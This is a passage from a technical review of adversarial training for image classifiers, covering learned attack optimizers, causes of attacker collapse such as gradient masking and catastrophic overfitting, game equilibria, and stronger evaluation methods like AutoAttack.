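The first term trains the classifier to predict the correct label on the clean image. The second compares the prediction on the perturbed image with the prediction on the clean one, and doesn't use the label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much clean accuracy the classifier may give up for stable predictions. The inner search has to start from a slightly noisy image because the two predictions are identical at δ = 0, so their difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

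Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network. Raising β from 2 to 3 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 48.22% to 49.67% and reduced clean accuracy from 85.22% to 83.82%. If a new method improves robustness but loses a similar amount of clean accuracy, the improvement is therefore weak evidence for the method, because changing β alone can produce the same result.

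### Gains of about a point

The table compares training with ten PGD steps to training with ten learned steps. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy under any of Xiong and Hsieh's attacks, which include PGD-100, C&W and the learned optimizer, but not AutoAttack.

| Classifier | Objective | Clean, PGD | Clean, learned | Worst, PGD | Worst, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer network | Standard | 99.17% | 99.20% | 94.28% | 95.51% |
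| MNIST, four-layer network | TRADES | 99.52% | 99.46% | 95.50% | 95.80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Standard | 81.11% | 81.22% | 40.75% | 42.89% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | TRADES | 78.08% | 80.76% | 45.94% | 47.23% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | Standard | 86.28% | 85.92% | 45.13% | 45.98% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | TRADES | 85.89% | 84.21% | 52.68% | 54.11% |

The learned optimizer improved the worst case in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. If it made no difference and each comparison were a fair coin toss, this would happen one time in 64. VGG-16 gives the best evidence, because its clean accuracy didn't fall under either objective and rose by 2.7 points with TRADES.

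The highest figure in the CIFAR-10 rows, 54.11%, is less convincing. It is 1.4 points above ordinary TRADES, but clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same trade-off by raising β from 2 to 3. Xiong and Hsieh would have had to compare the two methods at several values of β to show that the learned optimizer improves the trade-off itself on this network.

The gains also have to be larger than the differences between repeated runs. Xiong and Hsieh's tables give only the lowest of five runs, so they don't show how much the runs varied. Other work gives a rough idea:

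- *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports standard deviations of about 0.5 points over four runs of PGD training with added noise on CIFAR-10.
- Zhang and colleagues give variations of 0.07 to 0.33 points for TRADES on ResNet-18 with β between 1 and 5.
- In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), the standard deviation under PGD was 0.15 points over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes.

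If accuracies follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for both methods, the difference between the lowest of five runs and the lowest of another five varies about as much as a single run does. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gain of 0.85 points on the wide residual network is less than two standard deviations, and chance could plausibly explain it. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the same gain is more than four standard deviations. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gain of 2.1 points on VGG-16 in either case.

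Reporting the lowest run can also create a gap between methods with equal averages. If PGD training had a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the learned optimizer had one of 0.2, the learned optimizer's lowest of five runs would be about 0.35 points higher on average. Part of the gain could therefore come from steadier training, which would still be useful but is different from a higher average.

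The training settings are a bigger concern than chance. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that a small change in weight decay, the penalty that keeps a network's weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. It warns that such effects can outweigh the gains from proposed methods. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy when stopped at its best point, slightly more than the best published result for TRADES. That point was chosen using test results, although validation data gave a very similar curve.

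Xiong and Hsieh reasonably used the baselines' released code with its recommended settings. But under PGD-100, their PGD-trained wide residual network was nine points less accurate than the one Dong and colleagues trained with a stronger recipe. The networks and settings differ, but the gap is large enough that simple tuning might have improved the baseline considerably. It is unclear whether the learned optimizer would still add a point to the stronger baseline. Dong and colleagues' own method lost some of its lead when compared with that baseline.

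### A stronger attack at twice the cost

The learned optimizer slows adversarial training, whereas earlier learned attackers were meant to speed it up. On VGG-16, an epoch took 122 seconds with PGD and 268.5 seconds with the learned optimizer, or 2.2 times as long. With TRADES, the time rose from 189 to 443.5 seconds, or 2.3 times as long. The method still takes all ten gradient steps, and it must also backpropagate the ten losses through the chain of steps to update φ. The optimizer has few parameters, but it runs for every pixel value at every step. By contrast, training with Grad had taken roughly half as long as PGD training.

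So the extra time is justified only if it makes the attack stronger. Every method gets ten inner steps, but those steps don't take the same time for every method. Xiong and Hsieh report no comparison with PGD training at 20 or more steps, which would show whether PGD training could reach the same robustness in the same time without a second network.

The optimizer does use its ten steps well. These are the accuracies of the PGD-trained VGG-16 classifier under different attacks:

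| Attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 42.32% |
| Learned optimizer | 10 | 41.07% |
| PGD | 100 | 40.75% |
| Learned optimizer | 40 | 40.70% |

Ten steps of the learned optimizer had most of the effect of a hundred PGD steps. The optimizer had been trained alongside a different classifier, so its update rule also works on classifiers not used in its training. It remained effective when run for 40 steps, four times as many as in training. In Xiong and Hsieh's plots, its lead over PGD is largest in the first few steps, which is what the weights on early losses should encourage.

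The learned optimizer improves only the search steps for a given loss, and changing the loss made a larger difference on the TRADES-trained VGG-16 classifier. The learned optimizer left accuracy at 48.38%, while C&W, which compares class scores directly, lowered it to 45.94%.

Xiong and Hsieh checked for gradient masking with a transfer attack, applying perturbations computed on a separately trained PGD network to the VGG-16 classifiers. Accuracy was 63.17% for the classifier trained with the learned optimizer and 62.57% for the one trained with PGD. With TRADES, the figures were 67.09% and 65.41%. The transferred perturbations did less damage than direct attacks, as expected, so this test found no sign of masking. A further test on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine classes, is not very informative. After two epochs of fine-tuning and an attack five times as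 large as in training, the worst-case accuracies were 6.04% with the learned optimizer and 4.88% with PGD.

### Using a learned optimizer to test finished defences

If the main benefit is a stronger attack, a learned optimizer may be more useful for testing classifiers than for training them. A slow attack is acceptable in testing, and the classifier no longer changes while the optimizer trains. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, built an optimizer for this purpose, a two-layer LSTM with 20 hidden units per layer that again treats each pixel value separately.

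They changed the training in two ways. First, they treated the derivative of the clip as one during training, while still clipping perturbations to the ε-ball. Normally, when a step would carry a pixel past the edge of the ball, small changes in the step don't affect the clipped value, so the derivative is zero and the optimizer gets no signal. Over many steps, most of the signal can vanish.

The other change keeps the optimizer near PGD unless it finds something better. With sₜ now standing for the LSTM's output before multiplication by the step size, the objective is

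Σₜ [ L( f(x + δₜ), y ) − 0.1 · ‖sₜ − sign(uₜ)‖² ]

The second term penalizes departures from PGD's direction. In their tests, it made training converge faster and gave a stronger attack.

The optimizer, trained separately for each of four defences and limited to 20 steps, lowered accuracy by 0.14 to 0.16 points more than PGD did. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.01 points, so the improvement is real but tiny. Yang and colleagues also tried a convolutional network that received the gradient at every step. It was 0.6 to 0.9 points weaker than PGD on all four defences, which supports Xiong and Hsieh's preference for a small recurrent network.

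Training a new optimizer for every defence is inconvenient, so Yang and colleagues wanted one that works on defences it has never met. The full method trains on four defences at once. In each round, three of them form a *meta-train* set and the fourth a *meta-test* set:

1. Compute the optimizer's objective J_train on the three defences and take a trial step, φ′ = φ + b · ∇J_train(φ), where b is a small step size.
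2. Run the optimizer with the trial weights φ′ on the fourth defence and compute J_test(φ′).
3. Update the real weights φ to raise J_train(φ) + J_test(φ′).

As with the noise generator of Madaan and colleagues, the trial step rewards a large inner product of two gradients, here ∇J_train and ∇J_test. It therefore favours changes to φ that transfer from one defence to another.

The scheme lowered the accuracy of unseen defences by 0.04 to 0.07 points more than training on all four together, but most of the advantage over PGD seems to disappear when the optimizers are transferred. FastAT, one of the defences in both tests, kept 46.69% accuracy against plain PGD, 46.54% against an optimizer trained for it, and 46.68% or 46.69% against the transferred optimizers. These tests used the same number and size of steps.

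For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues combined the optimizer with ODI, an existing attack that chooses starting points to make the classifier's outputs as varied as possible. They ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points against 12 CIFAR-10 defences, four of which had been in the training set. The combined attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 12, by 0.03 to 0.40 points, and used 2,000 forward passes per image instead of 7,400. But much of this improvement came from ODI. Compared with ODI alone, the learned steps lowered accuracy by 0.05 to 0.18 points, or 5 to 18 of the 10,000 test images. On five CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers, without further training, the combined attack beat AutoAttack by at most 0.05 points and tied with it once.

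A learned rule thus improves an attack much less when the search is already long. Ten learned steps lowered a VGG-16 classifier's accuracy by 1.25 points more than ten PGD steps, but with 100 steps and 20 starting points, hand-made rules find nearly all the adversarial examples that the learned rule finds. Hand-made attacks had also already exposed most of the exaggerated claims. The defence with the largest drop among the 12 had a published robust accuracy of 62.14%, which AutoAttack reduced to 53.74% and the learned optimizer to 53.70%.

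## Why the attacker collapses: explanations from 2017 to 2021

*Attacker collapse* is what happens when a learned attacker's perturbations become weak, nearly identical, or effective only against the classifier it trains with. Training then seems to go well, because the classifier gets most perturbed images right, but other attacks break it easily. Four causes can produce this result, and they leave different traces:

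| Cause | What goes wrong | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The attack suits an earlier version of the classifier | Clean accuracy stays high, and even simple gradient attacks succeed |
| Gradient masking | The classifier's gradients stop leading to adversarial examples | Single-step attacks fail, but PGD or transferred perturbations succeed |
| Constant or saturated outputs | The perturbations stop depending on the image, or can no longer change | Swapping perturbations between images makes no difference |
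| Cycling | Each network undoes the other's last move | Old attacks work again, and the losses never settle |

Several of these causes can occur in the same training run, but they need different remedies. For example, a method that stops cycling does not help an attacker that lacks information.

### An attacker that falls behind

An image-only attacker goes out of date whenever θ changes, and extra attacker steps reduce the lag. Suppose each classifier step moves the best attack by one unit, and each attacker step closes a tenth of the remaining distance. The attacker then trails by nine units. Taking five attacker steps per classifier step cuts the lag to about 1.4 units, and halving the classifier's learning rate halves it in both cases. An attacker that receives the current gradient may not have to catch up.

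The Naive attacker, which left its classifier with 0.01% accuracy under PGD-20, fits this description. Jiang and colleagues also tested a slim version of Naive, and the results make gradient masking an unlikely cause. FGSM perturbations computed on that version's classifier left it with 28.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while FGSM perturbations from an ordinary network left it with 45.52%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 8.47% and 20.97%. The classifier's own gradients were therefore effective for finding adversarial examples, and training had failed to make it robust.

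### Minima that weaken the attack

A classifier can lower its loss under a single-step attack by becoming robust or by changing the shape of its loss until the attack finds only weak perturbations. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the second kind of solution a *degenerate minimum*.

For example, suppose an image has one pixel, ε = 1, and the loss falls in a straight line from 1 at δ = −1 to 0 at δ = 1, except for a tiny ripple around the clean image that makes the slope at δ = 0 positive. FGSM uses only the slope at δ = 0, so it moves to δ = 1 and the training loss is 0, although the worst permitted perturbation, δ = −1, gives a loss of 1.

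Tramèr and colleagues found this behaviour in Inception v3, an image classifier, after adversarial training on ImageNet. The training attack took one step toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. Against an ordinary Inception v3, this step produced on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack produced, compared with only 7% against the adversarially trained one.

Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the trained network's error under attack from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random step raised it only to 58.3%, because near the clean image the gradient had become less useful to the attack than a random direction.

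Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether the network had only learned to resist one type of perturbation, in which case perturbations computed on it should still fool other networks. These perturbations raised the error of an undefended Inception v4 to only 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3, so training had made the attack itself worse.

Masking can also harm an attacker that never receives the gradient as an input, because the attacker still needs it for training. By the chain rule, the gradient for φ on one image is

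∇_φ L = (∂g/∂φ)ᵀ · ∇ₓ L(f(x + g), y)

The last factor is the classifier's pixel gradient at the perturbed image, which can be too small to be useful. In a two-class problem, if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is only 0.001, so the attacker gets almost no training signal however poor its perturbation is. The gradient can also be large but misleading. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had a larger average gradient at clean images than the ordinary one (0.17 compared with 0.10).

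A learned attacker has one advantage over FGSM, because its training gradient is computed at the perturbed input. In the one-pixel example, an attacker that outputs δ = 1 receives the slope there, −0.5, which pushes δ back to the left. It may get stuck at the ripple, where the loss is about 0.5, or step over it and reach δ = −1. In both cases, the classifier's training loss is no longer zero.

Baluja and Fischer suggested training a generator to produce adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues warned that the generator's strength would probably need careful tuning, because one network could overpower the other and lead to similar degenerate minima. Wang and Yu later saw their classifier overpower their generator.

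Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as an alternative. It takes some of the perturbations from fixed networks, so the classifier cannot weaken them. With two or three fixed networks, the single-step attack again reached 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss. The highest error under any transferred attack fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But white-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, worked about as well as before, so reducing the masking did not make the classifier robust to an attacker who has its weights.

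### Labels that leak into the perturbation

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that an ImageNet classifier trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM images (86.2% to 88.7%, depending on ε) than on clean ones (76.6%). They called this *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and they believed the perturbation was so simple and predictable that the classifier could infer the label from it.

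Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues aimed their attack at the least likely class, which doesn't require the correct label. A classifier trained and tested this way had 77.3% clean accuracy and between 72.0% and 73.4% accuracy under attack. They also saw no leaking with iterative attacks, presumably because those attacks produce less predictable perturbations.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when perturbations are computed without true labels, and suggests that a small step in the attack direction may lower the loss. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), classifiers trained on either FGSM or the least-likely-class attack were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Starting the attack from a random point prevented this. These results fit the one-pixel example better than the idea of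 a hidden code, since a distorted loss near the clean image is enough to make a single step go in the wrong direction.

A learned attacker that receives the label could still produce a hidden code. Wang and Yu's label-only generator could produce just ten patterns, one per class, and a classifier could in principle recognise the pattern and ignore the photograph. Unlike FGSM, the generator trains to raise the loss, so training would push it to change its patterns once the classifier could recognise them. A simple test for leaking is to compare accuracy under the learned attacker with clean accuracy. The Grad-trained classifier passes easily, since it did much worse under its own attacker than on clean images.

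### Catastrophic overfitting

The one-step failure can also be sudden. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this *catastrophic overfitting* in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Their CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ordinary FGSM had 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Starting each FGSM step from a random point in the ε-ball raised PGD accuracy to 44.01%, and a slightly larger step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%.

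The fast method was a serious competitor to learned attackers because it needs only one attack gradient and no second network. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD with the same general speed-ups. PGD training was more robust, with 50.69% robust accuracy. When the fast method used a step of 16/255, twice the permitted ε, its robust accuracy fell to 0.00% again.

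*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks a collapse during FGSM training. In the first epochs, PGD never raised the average loss by more than 5% beyond what FGSM achieved. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

They also measured *gradient alignment*, the cosine between the loss gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ε-ball. It is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Alignment fell sharply when PGD accuracy did, as expected at a degenerate minimum. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) likewise found that FGSM and PGD produced similar losses early in single-step training and very different ones later.

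Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts work by making the perturbations more varied. Several groups added noise inputs and diversity terms to learned attackers for the same reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ε-ball, where each pixel changes by exactly ε, so that none remained in the interior. The classifier trained on these perturbations had 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training. They concluded that diversity "is not crucial here" but that it is crucial to search in several steps.

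One explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. After a random start and a step of 10/255, the clipped perturbation is about as long as one that changes every pixel by 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well (45.35% against 45.60%). This also explains the collapse at a step of 16/255, or 2ε. A step that large moves every pixel to the edge of the ball wherever it started, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

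Random starts only postpone the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that they worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse at larger ε too with GradAlign, which adds a term to the classifier's loss that rewards gradient alignment.

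The trigger for the collapse is less clear. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) says that work on earlier remedies does not adequately explain the mechanism. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the onset to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which fail to mislead the classifier. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further and produces more of them. Suppressing these examples prevented the collapse, which is better evidence of a causal link than their appearing at the same time.

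### How far the parallel with learned attackers holds

A classifier trained against a learned attacker can end up much like one trained with FGSM, with high accuracy under the training attack and little under another, but the causes are often different. After catastrophic overfitting, a classifier resists FGSM but fails under PGD. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Hamm and Mehra trained against AttNet failed under FGSM. Since a single gradient step easily fooled them, the cause was AttNet's narrow range of perturbations, not gradient masking.

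The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a rough check for collapse in other designs. The classifier trained against slim Grad had a gap of only 4.4 points (57.44% and 53.02%), so it shows no sign of collapse. Wang and Yu's small generator-trained classifier had a gap of 28.5 points, compared with 6.5 for the PGD-trained one. The larger gap might indicate some masking, but it is weak evidence alone because their undefended classifier had a gap of 56 points. None of these classifiers showed the clearest sign of catastrophic overfitting, which is higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images.

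The *linearization error* from *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) would be a more direct check. It measures how far the classifier's outputs near an image are from a linear prediction based on the gradient, and it doesn't depend on any particular attack. If it rose during training, that would show that the classifier was distorting its loss, even if the learned attacker still looked strong.

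The timing may differ too. FGSM uses a fixed formula, so it cannot adapt when the gradient at the clean image becomes misleading. A learned attacker can adapt if its training gradient is still useful and it gets enough steps, so it should recover from some collapses that are permanent under FGSM. Testing this would require measuring PGD accuracy throughout training, because the finished classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether robustness was lost suddenly or never developed.

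### Outputs that stop changing

Most attack generators end in ε · tanh(z), where z is the output of the last layer. At z = 5, the perturbation is already within 0.01% of ε. The slope of the tanh there is about 0.00018, so the gradient that reaches φ is more than 5,000 times smaller than at z = 0. If the classifier changes so that the pixel should move the other way, z has to move from 5 to −5. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales updates according to recent gradients, partly offsets the small gradient.

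The attacker's output is a problem when it cannot leave its corner of the ε-ball, or when it is at the same corner for every image. Reaching the edge of the ball is not itself a fault, since corner perturbations did not reduce robustness in the PGD experiment. With a size penalty instead of a fixed ε-ball, the output can also get stuck at zero, as it did when Lee and colleagues set c_g too high.

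Baytaş and Deb argue that a generator given only an image or its gradient may overfit to one subtle perturbation around that image, especially when it is trained to maximize the ordinary classification loss. Their generator instead starts from random numbers and learns to separate the classifier's internal features for clean and perturbed images. They measure this separation by *optimal transport*, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other.

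Dong and colleagues' results fit this argument, since their Gaussian generator produced a more robust classifier than their generator that gave a single perturbation per image. Wang and Yu's results don't fit it, because a generator with only ten possible perturbations left their classifier about as robust as a generator that could respond to every image. Repetitive output is therefore a plausible cause of collapse, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for masking.

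### Moving in circles

Even when both networks have good gradients and enough capacity, their updates may never settle. The game that Jiang and colleagues use to illustrate cycling, written here with θ and φ, is the simplest example:

min over θ, max over φ of θφ

Suppose one player chooses θ to minimize θφ and the other chooses φ to maximize it. The solution is (0, 0). If the players start at θ = 1 and φ = 0 and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each step sets θ′ = θ − 0.1φ and φ′ = φ + 0.1θ. They move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Their squared distance from the solution grows by 1% a step, from 1 to 1.01 to 1.0201 and so on. After about 63 steps, they have circled the solution once and are 37% farther from it than when they started.

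With alternating steps, the update to φ uses the new θ, so φ′ = φ + 0.1θ′. The quantity θ² + φ² − 0.1θφ then stays constant. Starting from (1, 0), the players no longer drift away from the solution, but stay at a distance between 0.976 and 1.026 without converging to it.

Raising the attacker's learning rate doesn't help in this game. If it is ten times higher, simultaneous updates follow a stretched spiral and diverge faster. Extra attacker steps have the same effect, because the slope in φ is θ, whatever φ is.

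The outcome changes if φ must stay between −1 and 1, as a perturbation must stay in the ε-ball. An attacker that trains to convergence before every classifier step always reaches φ = 1 while θ is positive. Each classifier step then lowers θ by 0.1, so θ reaches zero after ten steps and stays within 0.1 of it. The classifier is minimizing the worst-case loss |θ|, as PGD training is meant to do.

But the attacker needs more steps for this as θ gets closer to 0. Moving φ from −1 to 1 at a learning rate of 0.1 takes 40 steps when θ = 0.5 and 200 steps when θ = 0.1. A fixed number of steps, such as five, may be enough early in training but too few near the solution.

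Hamm and Mehra's repeated retraining on MNIST is the clearest case of cycling in real networks, since the second retraining destroyed the classifier's defence against the first attack. The same experiment on CIFAR-10 shows that retraining does not always cause cycling. With ε = 0.05, the error on the first-round perturbations was 42.5% after the first retraining and 42.2% after the second. After 40 rounds, it had fallen to 37.0%, although fresh FGSM attacks were slightly more effective than after round one, causing 58.8% error compared with 53.3%.

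### When the game has an equilibrium

A saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only its own move, is also called an *equilibrium*. The earlier two-point example has no equilibrium if the attacker must apply the same perturbation to both points and each player must choose a single fixed move.

The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. The classifier adds 0.1 or −0.1 to its score, each half the time, and the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the draw. A shared perturbation can shift the scores by at most 0.2 either way, so at least one of the two constants keeps the total shift below the points' margin of 0.15. The classifier then gets both points right at least half the time and one point right otherwise, so its mean error is at most 25%. The attacker can guarantee a mean error of at least 25% by pushing the scores up or down by 0.2 at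 random, because no constant lets the classifier get both points right against both pushes.

The need for randomness depends on what the players optimize and what they may do:

- With the logistic loss in place of the error rate, only the attacker has to randomize. The classifier's best constant is then zero.
- If the attacker can perturb each point separately, neither player has to randomize for the error rate. The classifier can add 0.1 and get exactly one point right. No other constant does better, because the attack lowers the two margins by 0.4 in total and they add up to only 0.3.

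So the equilibrium without randomness disappeared in this example only because the attacker had to share one perturbation. A shared attacker weakens the attack and can also create instability that the original problem doesn't have.

However, separate perturbations do not always restore an equilibrium. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) showed in *Randomization matters* that their version of the game has no equilibrium when both players are deterministic, and that under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one does better. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both players randomize in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* and proved that approximate equilibria always exist. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), who wanted to find attacks that transfer to unseen networks, proved in *Adversarial Example Games* that an equilibrium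 exists when a generator plays against a whole class of classifiers.

Trained networks don't meet the assumptions of such theorems, which typically require either that the players can randomize over their options or that the average of two permitted classifiers is also permitted. Networks of a fixed size fail the second condition, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs. They meet the first only in part, because an attacker with random input can represent only some distributions of perturbations, and most training runs produce a single deterministic classifier.

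The theorems also do not establish whether training will find the equilibrium. For example, the game θφ has an equilibrium at (0, 0), but simultaneous gradient steps move away from it.

### Comparing the remedies

The table gives the most direct comparison for each remedy. The figures come from different datasets and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Result without it and with it | Source |
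|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient as an input | Missing information | 0.01% and 51.17% accuracy under PGD-20, CIFAR-10 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Unequal learning rates | Missing information | No comparison | Jiang and colleagues |
| Extra attacker steps | Missing information, some cycling | More steps improved robustness on MNIST | Wang and Yu |
| Gradient penalty | Cycling | 89.7% and 36.4% error under a new AttNet, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Hamm and Mehra |
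| Random input with an entropy term | Repetitive outputs | 47.14% and 51.26% accuracy under PGD-100, CIFAR-10 | Dong and colleagues |
| Replay | Cycling | 48.9% and 51.1% accuracy on image corruptions | Rusak and colleagues |

Gradient input has by far the largest effect, although it also gives the attacker indirect access to the label. Gradient input offers little protection against masking, because a misleading gradient at the clean image misleads the attacker as well. The 2-Step attacker may be safer from masking because it gets another gradient at a point away from the clean image.

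Jiang and colleagues used unequal learning rates with Grad, borrowing the idea from GAN training. The classifier's rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 30, 60 and 90 epochs, while the attacker's stayed at 0.001. By the end, the attacker's rate had risen a thousandfold relative to the classifier's. This should reduce the attacker's lag, but Jiang and colleagues report no run with a constant ratio for comparison. Lee and colleagues had instead used a generator rate a thousand times lower than the classifier's.

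Extra attacker steps may not be necessary on every batch. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes FGSM training without random starts that switched to PGD for a few batches whenever catastrophic overfitting occurred. The classifier collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while training with random starts alone collapsed after about 15,000 batches. A similar rule could work for learned attackers, by running PGD on a small batch from time to time and training only the attacker whenever PGD did much better than it.

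The evidence for gradient penalties is mixed. In the game θφ with a step size of 0.1, Hamm and Mehra's penalty of γ = 1 shrinks the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 9% a step on average. Wang and Yu's γ = 0.01, which is smaller than the step size, only slows the growth of that distance from 1% a step without a penalty to 0.9%.

Hamm and Mehra also tested adding a penalty to alternating training with FGSM images. They attacked each MNIST classifier with fresh FGSM perturbations and with perturbations saved from the retraining rounds. The penalty lowered the highest error across these attacks at three of four values of ε, for example from 35.5% to 22.1% at ε = 0.4, but raised it from 13.0% to 14.4% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the error under fresh FGSM attacks at two values of ε and raised it at the other two.

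The benefit of diversity is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues' four-point gain is the best evidence for it, but the gain could come from shorter perturbations, since random perturbations tend to be shorter than ones that always reach the edge of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that shorter perturbations explained almost the whole benefit of random starts. Testing a generator without randomness, but with perturbations of the same average length, would show whether diversity itself helps.

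Replay deals with forgetting more directly than the other remedies do, and it has some theoretical appeal. In the game θφ with alternating steps, no single point on the path is the solution, but the average over a full turn is close to it. Drawing from saved attackers averages their attacks, which averaging their weights would not do. Replay's benefit of 2.2 points was measured on corruptions rather than adversarial examples, using generators that could only produce noise. Replay would have had little to correct on CIFAR-10, where Hamm and Mehra's classifier kept its defence against the first attack.

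## 2018–2021: stronger held-out attacks and what was left of the reported robustness

If the attacker collapses during training, the classifier can look robust until someone uses a different attack. A classifier's accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst permitted perturbations, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed. Most of the tests described so far used FGSM, C&W or PGD with at most 100 steps, and each defence's designers usually ran them. From 2018, other researchers attacked published defences with stronger methods, and many of the reported figures fell sharply.

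### Signs that the gradients are failing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that had been claimed, but not proven, to withstand white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on gradients that do not lead to adversarial examples. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the remaining two, one of which was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

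In most of the seven, the designers had built the obstacle in, for example by adding a step without a derivative or by making the network random. Training with a learned attacker leaves an ordinary classifier whose gradients anyone can compute, so the danger is masking that the classifier learns during training. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that can reveal either kind:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
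- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling inside the ε-ball finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

None of this should happen if the gradient attack works properly. For example, an attacker with no limit on perturbation size could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so any failure must come from the search.

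Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, appeared far more robust under its designers' own attack than under others. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because this encoding has no useful derivative, its designers devised a special attack and trained the classifier on it. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 80% accuracy under that white-box attack. A black-box attack, which used perturbations computed on another adversarially trained network, was stronger and lowered accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then attacked with the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they list for PGD training without the encoding.

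They concluded that testing with existing attacks is not enough, and that the designers of a defence should also try an *adaptive attack*, one built after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. For a classifier trained against a learned attacker, one such attack is to train a new attacker network against the finished classifier, as Hamm and Mehra had already done in 2017.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but fool the model on entirely different images, together they fool it on 80% of the images and leave 20% accuracy.

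Jiang and colleagues checked their Grad and 2-Step classifiers for all five signs. Besides the tests with more steps and with random perturbations, they raised ε on CIFAR-100 until it covered the whole pixel range, and PGD eventually fooled the classifiers on every image. Transferred perturbations were weaker than direct ones. The classifier trained against slim Grad had 69.95% accuracy under PGD perturbations transferred from a PGD-trained network and 53.02% under direct PGD-20.

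This is a more careful check than most defences received. But the signs come only from comparing attacks with each other, and two attacks can fail for the same reason. Athalye and colleagues caution that their list may not cover every case of masking.

### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Its settings are the same for every classifier, so the result does not depend on how well someone tunes the attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

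| Attack | How it searches | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the usual training loss, with automatic step sizes | Robustness that came from a badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search on a loss made from class scores, run for nine wrong classes | A training loss that is flat or misleading |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Examples missed when an attack only maximizes a loss |
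| Square Attack | Random search over square patches, using only the classifier's outputs | Gradients that are useless |

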